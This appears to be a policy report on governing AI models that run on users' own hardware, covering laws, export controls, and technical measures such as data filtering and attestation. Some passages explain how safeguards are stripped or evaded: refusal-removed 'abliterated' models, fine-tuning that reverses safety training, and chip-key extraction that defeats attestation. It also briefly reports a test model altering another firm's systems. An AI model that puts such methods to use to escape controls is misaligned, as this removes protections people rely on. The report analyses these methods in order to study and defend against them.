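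A company that cannot see its users may find it easiest to treat them all as children. The default settings would then turn off the chatbot's long-term memory and limit everyone to one hour at a time and two hours a day. An app can enforce the time limits offline using the phone's clock. But the company is not allowed to loosen them for a user unless it actually knows that the user is not a child, so adults could be unable to remove them, and some might switch to a downloaded model with no limits.

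Another new law may help such companies. From January 2027, operating system makers must ask for age information when someone sets up an account and pass an age range to apps that request it, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026). If this satisfies Adam's Law, a companion app could check that its user is over 18 without identifying them.

Adam's Law also requires companies to assess risks before release and commission independent audits. Companies can do both without reading users' conversations. But if a company has warned a parent of an imminent suicide threat, or knows that a child died or was seriously hurt because of its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. A company whose app stores conversations only on the phone has no copies to keep. It could upload them in case it needs them later, but users would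 lose much of the privacy that on-device models offer.

### Chinese rules on services

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. If users break the law through the service, the provider must warn them, restrict or end their access, keep records and inform the authorities. These duties are written for providers that can monitor the service, update its filters and revoke access.

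The measures exempt companies and research institutions that use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore do not cover a hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own server for its staff. On a natural reading, they also do not cover a person who runs it at home.

Under China's measures, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures do not distinguish between a model on a phone and one on a server, so a phone maker that offers an assistant to the public cannot avoid filing just because inference is local. The Chinese phone maker vivo has filed its BlueLM family, which includes versions small enough for a phone. The regulator's public list gives each model's name, company and filing date, but not where the model runs.

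The assessment suits on-device models because most of the testing happens before release. A 2024 technical standard for the assessment requires at least 1,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of them. Under the same standard, a service should suspend users who enter illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. A phone could keep that count offline, but the user might be able to reset it by reinstalling the assistant unless the count was linked to an account.

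Separate rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on July 15, 2026. The December 2025 draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, which an offline app can show. It also required a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, which is impossible when the phone has no connection.

### Marking AI-generated images, video and audio

The California AI Transparency Act, passed as SB 942 in 2024 and amended in 2025 by AB 853, took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires companies to mark the images, video and audio that their systems produce, but not text, so it matters mainly for language models that can also generate these.

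The mark, which the Act calls a latent disclosure, identifies the company, the system and the time of creation in a form that software can read. The company must also provide a free tool that checks content for its marks.

At first these duties applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. That threshold was hard to apply to local models because developers cannot count the people who run downloaded copies. SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, 2026, removed it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. A hobbyist who publishes a modified image generator may therefore have the same duties as a large company, though the hobbyist can direct users to someone else's checking tool.

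The Act requires marks that are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only "to the extent technically feasible". *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* (2026), written for software developers while the bill was pending, points out that anyone who holds the weights can disable the marking step in an afternoon. It argues that the feasibility wording therefore either excuses open-weight developers almost entirely or makes their models illegal to publish in California. The first reading seems more likely, because lawmakers also provided for companies that modify a system after receiving it. A court could still expect developers to include marking in the software they publish, even if users can remove it.

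#### From revoking a licence to sending a notice

Under the original Act, a company that licensed its system to others had to require them to preserve the marking capability. If the company learned that a licensee had disabled marking, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). The licensee then had to stop using the system.

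GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in objecting that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable. Kühn (2026), in *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, that GitHub had misdescribed how these licences work and that the AI systems in question are not free software. Apache 2.0 does not let a developer end a user's licence for removing a mark, whether or not the systems qualify as free software.

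SB 1000 replaced the revocation duty, which had been in effect for 59 days. A company that knows an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies now has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. The process can take a week. If the licensee does not report, or reports that it has done neither, the company must tell the state's attorney general.

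The developer of an open-weight model can follow this procedure because sending a notice does not require access to the licensee's machine. The Act also does not require the developer to look for violations. The developer might have to send a notice to a well-known app company that announced it had removed the marks from a model, but would not have to search for thousands of anonymous users who had done the same.

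#### Download sites and social networks

From January 1, 2027, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) bars sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly providing a system that does not place the required marks. The Act sets no minimum size for these sites, so the rule could reach a university's download page as well as Hugging Face. The rule also covers systems from small developers because SB 1000 removed the user threshold. A text-only model should be unaffected because the Act does not require it to mark anything.

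Much will depend on what counts as knowing, because a site that examines its models carefully could create evidence against itself, while one that never tests them may know very little. The developers' article predicts that cautious sites will filter models, block users by location or require uploaders to vouch for compliance instead of examining each model. This seems plausible, given how many models the larger sites carry.

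Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000. For developers, large platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer in violation for 30 days could owe $150,000. The clause on daily violations does not mention download sites.

Also from January 2027, social networks and other platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for standard marks in the content they distribute and show users what they find. The California Legislature's *AB 2713* (2026) confirms that they need not act on marks in other formats. If a home user removes the mark from an image, the platform has nothing to detect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) reports that Senator Becker, the bill's sponsor, was concerned that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic. Showing users the results of hidden marks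 could create the same impression.

### Rules for developers of the largest models

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. That is ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and far more than any phone model needs. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* summarises the law's main duties as publishing safety frameworks, reporting critical safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework.

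A developer can meet much of SB 53 before anyone downloads its model by writing the framework, testing the model and publishing a report on the results. Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under SB 53, so an open-weight developer must publish the report even if it does not run a service. The whistleblower rules protect the developer's employees wherever the model runs.

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires safety plans and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These deadlines suit companies that monitor their own servers. As with the EU's reporting duty, an open-weight developer that never learns of an incident does not break either law by failing to report it.

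California has also created a framework for independent audits of AI systems. Auditors can test a published model at least as easily as a hosted one, since they can run their own copy. Their findings would not cover changes users make to it afterwards.

Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill, developers would have had to build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a very large model. The final text limited this requirement to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A company hosting its own model would have needed a working switch, but an open-weight developer would not have had to stop copies on other people's computers. The limit made it possible for developers to comply, but it also meant that publishing a model's weights would exempt most copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

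California may return to the question. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported in November that the state had recommended ongoing oversight requirements for developers and ways to respond to emergencies. An emergency order addressed only to developers would have the same limit.

### Rules that apply to acts and products

A law can avoid relying on a provider's control of a model by regulating what people do with it. California's SB 1050, which takes effect in January 2027, covers adverts that prominently feature a synthetic performer, a computer-generated figure or voice that seems human but does not depict a particular real person. Whoever creates such an advert and has it published must disclose that the performer is synthetic, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).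 The advertiser has the same duty whether it made the video with a hosted service or on an office computer. The authorities can start from the published advert without the software's logs, though they may need other evidence that the performer is synthetic.

California's AB 1609 applies a similar approach to customer service. Large businesses may not present a chatbot as human and must make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes if they ask. These rules are as easy to enforce against a business that runs an open-weight model on its own server as against one that uses ChatGPT.

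Product bans also work for offline models, because an inspector can buy a product and examine it even if it has never connected to the internet. SB 867 prohibits the manufacture and sale, until 2031, of toys for children under 16 that contain companion chatbots. The ban would not affect a parent who makes such a toy at home from an old phone and a chat program, unless the parent sells it.

Britain has gone further by targeting possession of a tool. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Its definition of a generator included information in electronic form, which should cover the add-on files that may fall outside the AI Act's new ban. An ordinary image model would remain legal to own even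 if someone could misuse it.

Police still have to find the person, perhaps through someone who shares the files, a download record or a search for other evidence. If they seize a computer, the file on its disk can help prove possession, whereas a person who used a hosted service may never have had a copy of the tool. Encryption can prevent investigators from reading the file, and an offender may delete it.

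The table applies the rules to models running on hardware that users or customers control.

| Rule | Power it assumes | Who has the duty locally | Can the state enforce it locally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot laws | Control over the chatbot, age checks and some usage records | Company that sells the app; often nobody if the user assembles the chatbot | Yes against app companies, though reporting is harder; hardly at all against home users |
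| China's generative AI service rules | Monitoring, filter updates and revocation | Company offering the assistant to the public | Yes for filing and testing before release; partly afterwards |
| California's marking rules | Control over how the system produces media | Developer of the system | Partly, because users can remove the marks |
| California's rule for download sites, from 2027 | Ability to refuse downloads | The site | Yes for new downloads, if the site knows of the breach; no for existing copies |
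| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Control before release, then knowledge of incidents | Developer of a frontier model | Yes before release; afterwards only for incidents the developer learns of |
| SB 1047's shutdown clause (vetoed) | Ability to stop the model | Developer, for copies it controls | No for copies held by others |
| California's rules on synthetic performers and toys | None | Advertiser, manufacturer or seller | Yes, once the authorities find the advert or toy |
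| UK offence on abuse-image generators, as proposed in 2025 | None | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies the tool | Yes, if police find the person and the file |

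## Controls on publishing, hosting and exporting model weights

A state can punish people for what they do with local models only if it can find them. It can act earlier through the companies involved before a model reaches a private machine. Developers decide whether to publish the weights, websites distribute them, hosting firms run the models for people who lack the hardware, and chipmakers sell the processors.

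### Four places to intervene

Outside testers can examine the exact file a developer plans to release, and a government could make publication conditional on their results. But testers can miss abilities that users later bring out with better tools or further training, and a developer in another country may never submit its model.

Download sites can refuse or remove files, and usually know which account uploaded each one, but many models with weakened safeguards remain available. CBS News reported that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a common word for models with their refusals removed. Some of these are probably the same model in different sizes. The site could easily delete them, but uploaders could choose another word, and people can exchange files without a site. California's 2027 rule on media generators without the required marks will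 test whether a duty on download sites works. A government could extend the same duty to models that fail safety tests.

Hosting firms matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3 is too big for home computers, so almost everyone who uses it has to rent servers or send requests to a host. The host has the same four powers over its customers as the developer of a closed model. Developers can also keep some influence over large hosts by contract. K3's licence, for example, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

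It is harder to check a customer who rents a bare server and loads a model onto it, because the cloud company does not normally read the prompts. A host in another country may also ignore a government that wants a model blocked.

Hardware controls mainly affect training. The United States bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to mainland China but lets approved buyers there purchase limited numbers of the older H200, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Officials can check orders and shipments, but find it harder to learn who uses a chip afterwards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had relied on restricted Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand.

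Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls chip controls expensive speed bumps. He cites a study of a 2007 American rule that reduced China's imports of the targeted goods in the short term but also led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents. A delay could still be worthwhile if governments and companies use the time to prepare.

Chip controls hardly affect home users. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that manufacturers planned to release more than thirty laptops in autumn 2026 with a new Nvidia chip and up to 128 GB of memory. Such laptops can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters, and a government would struggle to restrict them without also restricting ordinary computers.

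| Point of control | What someone can check | Who can check | What slips past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to publish | The model's abilities and safeguards | Developer, outside testers, a regulator | Later changes; developers that refuse tests |
| Download sites | Files, names and uploaders' accounts | The site | Renamed copies, foreign sites, private transfers |
| Hosting firms | Customers, prompts and amount of use | The host | Bare rented servers, foreign hosts, models that run at home |
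| Hardware sales | Buyers and shipments | Sellers and export officials | Smuggling, remote use, consumer computers |

### Export controls before and after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. American export law treats published and unpublished weights differently.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful published model. If a developer had published a model trained with more computation than any earlier published model, other companies could therefore have exported the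 weights of more closed models without a licence. The second exemption makes sense if training computation is a good measure of ability, because restricting exports of a model achieves little when anyone can download a more capable one.

The Commerce Department abandoned the wider framework that May. A year later, it was not enforcing the rule on model weights (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

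The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 through a letter to one company. Besides the rule on military intelligence, it invoked a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department could perhaps send a similar letter to an American developer about to publish dangerous weights. Such an order would fit export law better than one about a hosted model, because publishing weights sends the file itself abroad.

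The government has fewer options once model weights are published. Stout explains that American export rules generally do not cover freely published software. The Commerce Department could put Moonshot on its Entity List, which would restrict what American firms may supply to the company, but Americans could still download its models. The president also has emergency powers over foreign trade, but the law that grants them exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

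According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. A defence bill in December 2025, for example, required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The Pentagon can search its own computers for the models, but nobody could search those of every American company.

### Licences and free speech

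A licensing law could require developers to get permission before publishing models above some level of ability. A US court might treat this as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place, which the First Amendment rarely allows.

The closest precedent dates from the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. A federal judge ruled that code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel found the restrictions unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing finished. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) notes that the case never produced a final appellate ruling.

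The argument that weights are speech is weaker than it was for Bernstein's program, because a programmer can learn how a method works by reading source code, but nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers. But developers publish weights partly so that researchers can study them, and in that respect publishing weights resembles publishing scientific data.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment covers model weights, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The usual protections against censorship are clear standards, a prompt decision, an appeal to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June letter to Anthropic set no clear standard, so it would be a poor template for such a system. A licensing law that covered only weights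 would not restrict research papers, so a developer without a licence could still describe how it had trained its model.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. On July 22 Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, using a platform designed to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations could be "on the table". Stout objects that this alleged misconduct involved fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, and that the company whose API Moonshot had used was best placed to stop it. Moonshot could have done the same things without releasing its weights.

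On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and organisations published an open letter defending open weights. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower measures. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). CBS News put the number of signatory companies at more than 70, and the list continued to grow.

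Anthropic replied on July 27, the day Moonshot uploaded K3's weights. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent that.

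Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed three other measures, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026): tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of lobbying against its Chinese competitors. The first two measures would hurt those competitors, but mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too.

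By August the White House was running a voluntary safety review of new models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the review apparently excluded open-weight models, and he thinks the industry's campaign was partly responsible. Little about the review is public, so its scope is uncertain. MacCarthy notes that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and that Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, 1.2. If the exclusion applies, officials could review closed models like 1.1 but not the stronger 1.2, whose weights nobody could recall once they were published.

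In September, Sharma reported that the administration was considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The order would avoid some of the legal problems of a download ban because it would regulate a service. It would have little effect on companies that run the models on their own machines.

### China's draft export controls

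American restrictions may matter less if China stops its own companies from publishing their best models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their models, up to a ban on public release. Days later, President Xi Jinping publicly praised open-source AI.

On October 16 the ministry and its science counterpart proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export restrictions, 23 of them related to AI. The draft's thresholds for large models include 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, with 2.8 trillion. The ministries asked for comments by November 15.

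One part of the announcement took effect at once, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that licensing Chinese technology abroad triggers this requirement, but that it is less clear what counts as exporting a model. Publishing weights under an open licence might qualify.

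The draft does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. Chinese developers could therefore still serve their strongest models to foreign users, and would keep the power to monitor those users and cut off their access. A developer might also avoid the size threshold by publishing a smaller, distilled model.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October article from CNAS, described the draft as a sign that Beijing's long support for open-weight models may be shifting. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads it as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the releases if it wanted to. The exemption for hosted services and the small number of models above the thresholds suggest she is right for now.

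### Why irreversibility favours waiting

The main argument for checking models before release is that nobody can undo publication. A developer that hosts a model first can learn from its use and still publish the weights later.

Suppose waiting *t* years costs the public *B* a year in lost benefits. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious danger that earlier tests missed, *q* the chance that the waiting period reveals it, and *H* the harm from publishing it. Waiting is worthwhile if

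*p × q × H > B × t*

If, to take invented figures, delaying the release of a model's weights would forgo $100 million in benefits a year, a six-month delay would cost $50 million. With a 1 per cent chance of a hidden danger and a 50 per cent chance of finding it in that time, waiting is worthwhile if the harm would exceed $10 billion. A small chance of a very large harm can therefore justify a delay.

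Opponents reply that a new model should be compared with the models people already have. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposed this test in 2024 and called it marginal risk. If a criminal can get the same help from an older model or a search engine, publishing a new model adds little danger. Anthropic itself used this kind of reasoning to defend Fable 5, showing that a published Chinese model could write the same exploit code.

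The argument also applies to models that others are about to publish. If there is a chance *r* that someone else will soon release an equally dangerous model, waiting prevents only a share 1 − *r* of the expected harm. With *r* at 90 per cent, the harm in the example would have to exceed $100 billion to justify the wait. Waiting therefore makes more sense for the developer of the strongest open model, whose release would add abilities that people cannot get elsewhere, than for a developer that is catching up.

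However, if every developer assumes that the others will publish, they all will, without anyone checking whether the result is acceptable. The baseline also rises with each release, so a regulator could instead compare every new model with what the public could do at a fixed date. The rule would have to cover all the leading developers, including the Chinese ones, or *r* would stay high. MacCarthy proposes making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, and using access to that market as leverage in talks with China.

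Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes legal protection so that American developers can cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. This would give users an alternative to Chinese models, but a company that feared distillation might refuse the deal.

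### Whom a ban would stop

AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a US ban on published weights would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download them. MacCarthy answers that governments ban plenty of things that some people obtain anyway, including guns and child abuse images. He also argues that people need a site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company to get or run a dangerous model, and that a US ban could reach those businesses.

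MacCarthy's reply is strongest for models the size of K3, which few people can run without a host, and weak for models that fit on a laptop, which people can run after a single download from a foreign site. Even for large models, a ban would do little to stop a hacker who uses servers outside the United States. It might still discourage casual misuse, but the companies most likely to obey would include many that use the models to defend themselves.

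MacCarthy also rejects the argument that safety tests are pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. He points out that customers can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, through fine-tuning. The comparison is limited because the provider of a hosted model can stop a customer from fine-tuning it and close the account. Tests of open models would be more informative if testers removed the refusals before measuring what the model could do.

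### Whether defenders need the same models

The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Their best example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in, which the filters on closed models hindered. Stout adds that billions of devices cannot depend on a $200-a-month subscription for their security, and that open models could check for phishing and review logs much more cheaply. He also points out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the defensive systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source.

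thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, replies that equal access is not enough. If everyone gets a model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish repairing their software. Defenders therefore need the better model first. Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into attacks before users received them supports this concern. A developer could give defenders early access and publish the weights later, but it would have to decide who counts as a defender, and a small hospital might not make the list.

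Giving defenders a head start before a model's weights are released helps only if they can use the time to fix vulnerabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while defences against it would take years. People's immunity cannot be updated as quickly as software. If he is right about the models' abilities, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders in biology, and delaying its release by a few months would not solve the problem.

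The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, published on November 17, argues that the greater risk now is that government restrictions will hurt innovation and liberty. Just Security warns that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, users around the world would turn to Chinese models. Both are good reasons not to restrict open models in general, but they matter less for a narrow rule that would delay only models that failed a test for biological weapons.

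## Technical substitutes for provider control on the user's device

Rules on publishing weights can work only until the file reaches a private computer, so engineers have proposed controls that would travel with the file. Because developers cannot update a filter on someone else's machine, they could build safety into the weights and ship a small filter program to run beside the model. Expiring keys could replace revocation and rate limits, and on-device logs could replace monitoring.

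### Leaving dangerous material out of the training text

Users who remove a published model's refusals gain access to whatever dangerous knowledge is in its weights. Researchers have tried to prevent this with extra safety training, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that others could undo all these methods within several hundred rounds of adjustments to the weights. They tested whether a model would be harder to convert to harmful use if it had never been trained on the dangerous material.

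Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed biology text relevant to weapons from some of the training data. A program searched every document for terms on a list. In the strictest version, it discarded any document containing two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

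The team then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a test that scored each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

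The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful topic. It quickly stopped working even when the team trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not affect the filtered models. Companies often fine-tune the models they download, so they could remove a safeguard like this by accident.

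The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied by someone else, and did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right papers could read them without a model. That limits the added danger, although a strong model might still help a novice understand them.

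Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Studies that removed toxic text from training data found the resulting models sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. If so, filtering would not have stopped Gemma from inventing accusations against a senator. The team also tried mixing false biology into the final phase of training, but this did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores.

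The team acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. Good training text may be harder to get. The dataset and tests the team used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require scarcer expertise.

### Making the knowledge slower to relearn

Removing whole documents from training data discards useful text along with the dangerous parts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to learn much that is dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, that model did only as well as an unfiltered model would with about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

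The gap narrowed when researchers tried to restore the medical knowledge. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text to relearn it as a model that had gone through unlearning, a process that tries to erase a subject after training. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model. Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

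In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined data filtering with a second defence. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps to adjust the weights so that the model became worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

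| Defence, in a model with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and repeated suppression | 2.09 million |

Suppression made relearning take about 20 times as much training, but it also damaged some of the model's knowledge of biology. Relearning still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 1.6 million words, or 0.01 per cent of the text used to train the model. Every defence failed within the amount of training that Glarou and Jaggi tried.

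This is consistent with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and tested only whether the models could again predict ordinary medical prose, while *Deep Ignorance* tested technical questions. Neither number is a good estimate of what a real attacker would need.

It is also unclear whether filtering protects larger models better. Rathi and Radford found that their larger filtered models started further behind unfiltered ones. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing document filtering took slightly fewer tokens for the largest model (0.10 million) than for the smallest (0.13 million). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studied models of up to 3 billion parameters trained without viral proteins, found that filtering was harder to undo in larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400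 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so applying any of these results to the strongest open-weight models is a large extrapolation.

Even if removing dangerous material from the training data had a durable effect, it would be a poor substitute for a filter update, because the developer has to choose what to remove before training. If people discover a new danger a month after release, the developer can only train another model. Hacking may be especially difficult to remove, since it overlaps with ordinary programming. A closed provider could train a model without dangerous biology and let trusted researchers look up what they need in a separate database, but on a private machine, anyone who has the papers could give them to the model. Casper and colleagues still list choosing training data and testing models against realistic tampering as open problems for open-weight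 models.

### Filters that run beside the model

A developer can publish a filter as a separate model that checks prompts and answers on the user's device. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, comes in versions with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, the larger version needs about 4 GB of memory, as much as many of the models it would check. Meta compressed the smaller version to 440 MB and ran it on an ordinary Android phone at 30 tokens a second or more.

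In Meta's own English-language tests, the compressed filter scored about 0.90 and the 8-billion-parameter version about 0.94 on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The compressed filter wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of harmless exchanges, and the larger one about 4 per cent. At 8 per cent, someone who asked 50 harmless questions a day would get about four false alarms. Ordinary use may produce fewer, because test sets often contain borderline cases, but even one a day would tempt people to turn the filter off.

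Users can delete a local filter from a machine they control. On a locked phone, the vendor decides which program runs the model. On an office computer, the employer can require the filter and prevent staff from changing the settings. A local filter therefore protects people who want it, such as parents or a company worried about its chatbot, and restrains others only when someone else administers the machine.

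Users are more likely to leave a check on if it benefits them. The local model that Alkiek and colleagues trained to detect its own wrong answers can also pass doubtful questions to a person. The check needs no second model and adds no measurable delay. In five of six comparisons, it left fewer wrong answers than standard confidence measures did when the same share of questions went to a person. A clinician has good reason to keep such a check on, but it only detects wrong answers, so it would not stop a correct answer that helps a criminal.

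### Weights that open only on approved hardware

A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a local model later cannot publish its weights in readable form, but it can distribute an encrypted file and control who gets the key. However, the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and its owner could then copy them. Some processors can prevent this by creating a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read.

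Remote attestation lets a developer check, over a network, that the weights will open only inside such an area:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip at the factory and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the sealed area starts, the chip computes a hash of the software loaded into it.
3. The developer's server sends a random number, so that the machine cannot reuse an old report.
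4. The chip signs a report containing the hash, the random number and a new public key that the sealed area has just created.
5. The server checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares the hash with those of the software it has approved.
6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this sealed area can open it. The area then decrypts the weights and starts the model.

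The approved software can include a filter and a counter. Removing either would change the software's hash, and the server would not send the key. In principle, this restores much of the control a provider loses when a model leaves its servers.

The technology is most mature in data centres. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) classifies twenty ways of governing models while they run and estimates that attestation is two to three years from general use. Google Cloud offers sealed computing to its customers, and Nvidia supports it on its H100 and B200 processors, which are rare in homes. None of the four large hosting services that Ansari examined lets ordinary users of its models check an attestation report.

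The owner of a machine also has physical access to the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract protected data from Intel and AMD server processors, including some of the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key could forge a report and receive the weights outside any sealed area. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but the developer still could not recover weights already sent out.

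### Leases and the problem of being offline

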